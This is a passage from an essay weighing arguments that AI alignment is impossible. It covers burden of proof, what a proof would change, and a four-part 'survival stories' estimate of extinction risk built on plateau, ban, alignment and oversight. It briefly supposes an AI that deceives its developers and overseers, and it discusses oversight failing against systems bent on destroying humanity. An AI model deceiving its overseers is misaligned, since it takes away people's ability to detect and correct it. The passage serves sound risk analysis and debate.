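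A well-meaning superintelligence might also foresee the drift. One reader imagined a villager who loves his neighbours, is bitten by a werewolf, and learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon. He would do something about it before then. A defender replied that an AI that discovered alignment was impossible might give up on people and pursue some other goal. But the argument is supposed to work whatever values the machines start with, so the defender can't assume that their concern for people was weak. If the drift takes centuries, machines that cared about people would have time to close the factories or hand them back.

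The argument also leaves out some superintelligences. Ellen's *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* defines artificial general intelligence as machinery that can keep operating without people, which excludes a superintelligence that depends on people for its chips and electricity. So the existence claim would not follow even if step 5 were true. Companies might find this dependence expensive and try to end it, which would be a reason for governments to require it.

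### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control advanced AI. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. Ellen suggests that safe AI could turn out to be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

Engineers have seldom waited for such a proof. The Wright brothers had no proof that they could build a machine capable of controlled flight, but they had seen birds fly. Perpetual motion is different because it would violate the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics, whereas no known law rules out a highly capable mind with good aims.

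Some people are both clever and kind, which gives us some reason to think that a mind could be both superintelligent and aligned, just as birds gave us reason to think that flying machines were possible. People are physical systems, or at least depend on physical brains, and nothing known in physics or logic implies that greater ability must destroy kindness. So a superintelligent, aligned mind is probably possible. One candidate is a simulation of the wisest and kindest people running at 10,000 times normal speed, which would do more than a year's thinking in an hour.

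Ellen's side objects that such a simulation would run on hardware with needs of its own, but that matters only if the simulated people also have to run the factories. A better objection is that power corrupts, so someone who is kind at normal speed might not stay kind when running 10,000 times faster. So the argument isn't a proof, but it still counts heavily against the existence claim.

None of this shows how to build an aligned mind. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before they could fly themselves. This gap between knowing that something is possible and knowing how to do it explains how Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, can think that the problem is solvable. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, but said he wasn't claiming that anything on it was "impossible in principle". He meant that people were not on course to solve the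 problem in practice, in time and on the first attempt that mattered. He had once said that with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances.

Failure so far is also weak evidence of impossibility. Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it has no solution. He suggests that if alignment has no clean solution, it may break down into a long list of fairly easy tasks.

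When neither side has a proof, assigning the burden of proof can settle what people should do, but not what they should believe. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. A regulator can keep the drug off the market without believing it is dangerous, as long as she thinks that approving a dangerous drug would be worse than delaying a safe one. Yampolskiy's complaint is a good reason to demand strong evidence before anyone switches on a superintelligence, but a poor reason to believe that such evidence can never exist. It is reasonable to think that aligned superintelligence is probably possible, to be much less sure that anyone will manage to build it, and to require more evidence from people who want to try than from people who want to wait.

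### What a proof would change

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, and concluded that it would not. A contributor to an online forum asked what would have happened if the answer had been yes, and proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. With such a proof, a senator could ask the head of an AI company why it was building something that nobody could ever guarantee was under control. Christiano also thought that a proof would make it easier for people to agree not to build dangerous systems.

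Others doubted the proof would have much effect. The head of the company could answer that its assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. The physicists knew what they meant by igniting the atmosphere, whereas any proof about alignment would depend on definitions of "superintelligence" and "aligned" that people could reject. One reader added that the reaction is too dangerous to start as long as nobody knows how to contain it, whether or not containment is possible in principle.

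The effect should also depend on which claim somebody proved. A new proof of the general-test claim should change very little, since programmers write software that reliably stops despite Turing's theorem. A proof of the certification claim would mean that every launch is a gamble, but a company that was 99.9 per cent sure of its system might launch it anyway. A proof of the existence claim or the construction claim would be closest to a yes from the physicists.

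How much would humanity lose if alignment were impossible? Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to estimate this. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
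- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of success gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. The table shows this and three of the paper's other examples. The last column repeats each calculation with the chance of alignment set to zero.

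| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 43.2% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

A proof that alignment is impossible would make the most difference to the risk estimates of people who had relied on alignment. It would not make the world more dangerous, because alignment would have been impossible all along, and it might make the world safer by increasing support for a ban. If the proof raised the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of a ban from 50 to 75 per cent, their estimate of the risk would fall back to 6.25 per cent.

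The standard for "alignment" in this calculation is also very low. An AI that cared nothing for people but left them alone would meet it. A proof that no system can satisfy everyone's preferences would therefore not change the alignment column. Ellen and Landry's argument, if it worked, would reduce that column to zero, and probably the oversight column too.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and the risk is at least 5 per cent. They say their method puts the burden of proof on sceptics about the danger, who have to explain how humanity will survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. This starting point affects the answer. If humanity could survive in a way nobody has thought of, the calculation counts that outcome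 as destruction. A list of ways humanity could be destroyed has the opposite fault, because it counts any outcome not on the list as survival.

Multiplying the four chances as if they were independent can also mislead. An AI that defeats alignment by deceiving its developers will probably deceive its overseers as well. If that cuts the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50 to 20 per cent, the risk rises from 6.25 to 10 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns about multiplying the chances of avoiding different catastrophes, which may overlap or share causes. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) treats the survival stories as a reminder of the philosophical limits of such "linear" models of risk.

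Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight because small risks add up over thousands of years. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the yearly risk halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. They doubt that the yearly risk would fall so steadily, because they expect new AI abilities to outpace safety methods sometimes.

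If alignment were impossible, a ban would matter more, and they see a conflict between preventing accidents and getting a ban. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody intervenes, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. A disaster in 2030 might have led to a ban. They want safety researchers to use accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. A law requiring companies to report near misses could help researchers make that argument without anybody having to die.

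The 2026 calls to pace AI development ask for much less than a ban. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A wait gives researchers time to improve both alignment and oversight. If alignment were impossible, the extra time could help only oversight, and if oversight could not last either, waiting would not solve the problem, however long it lasted.
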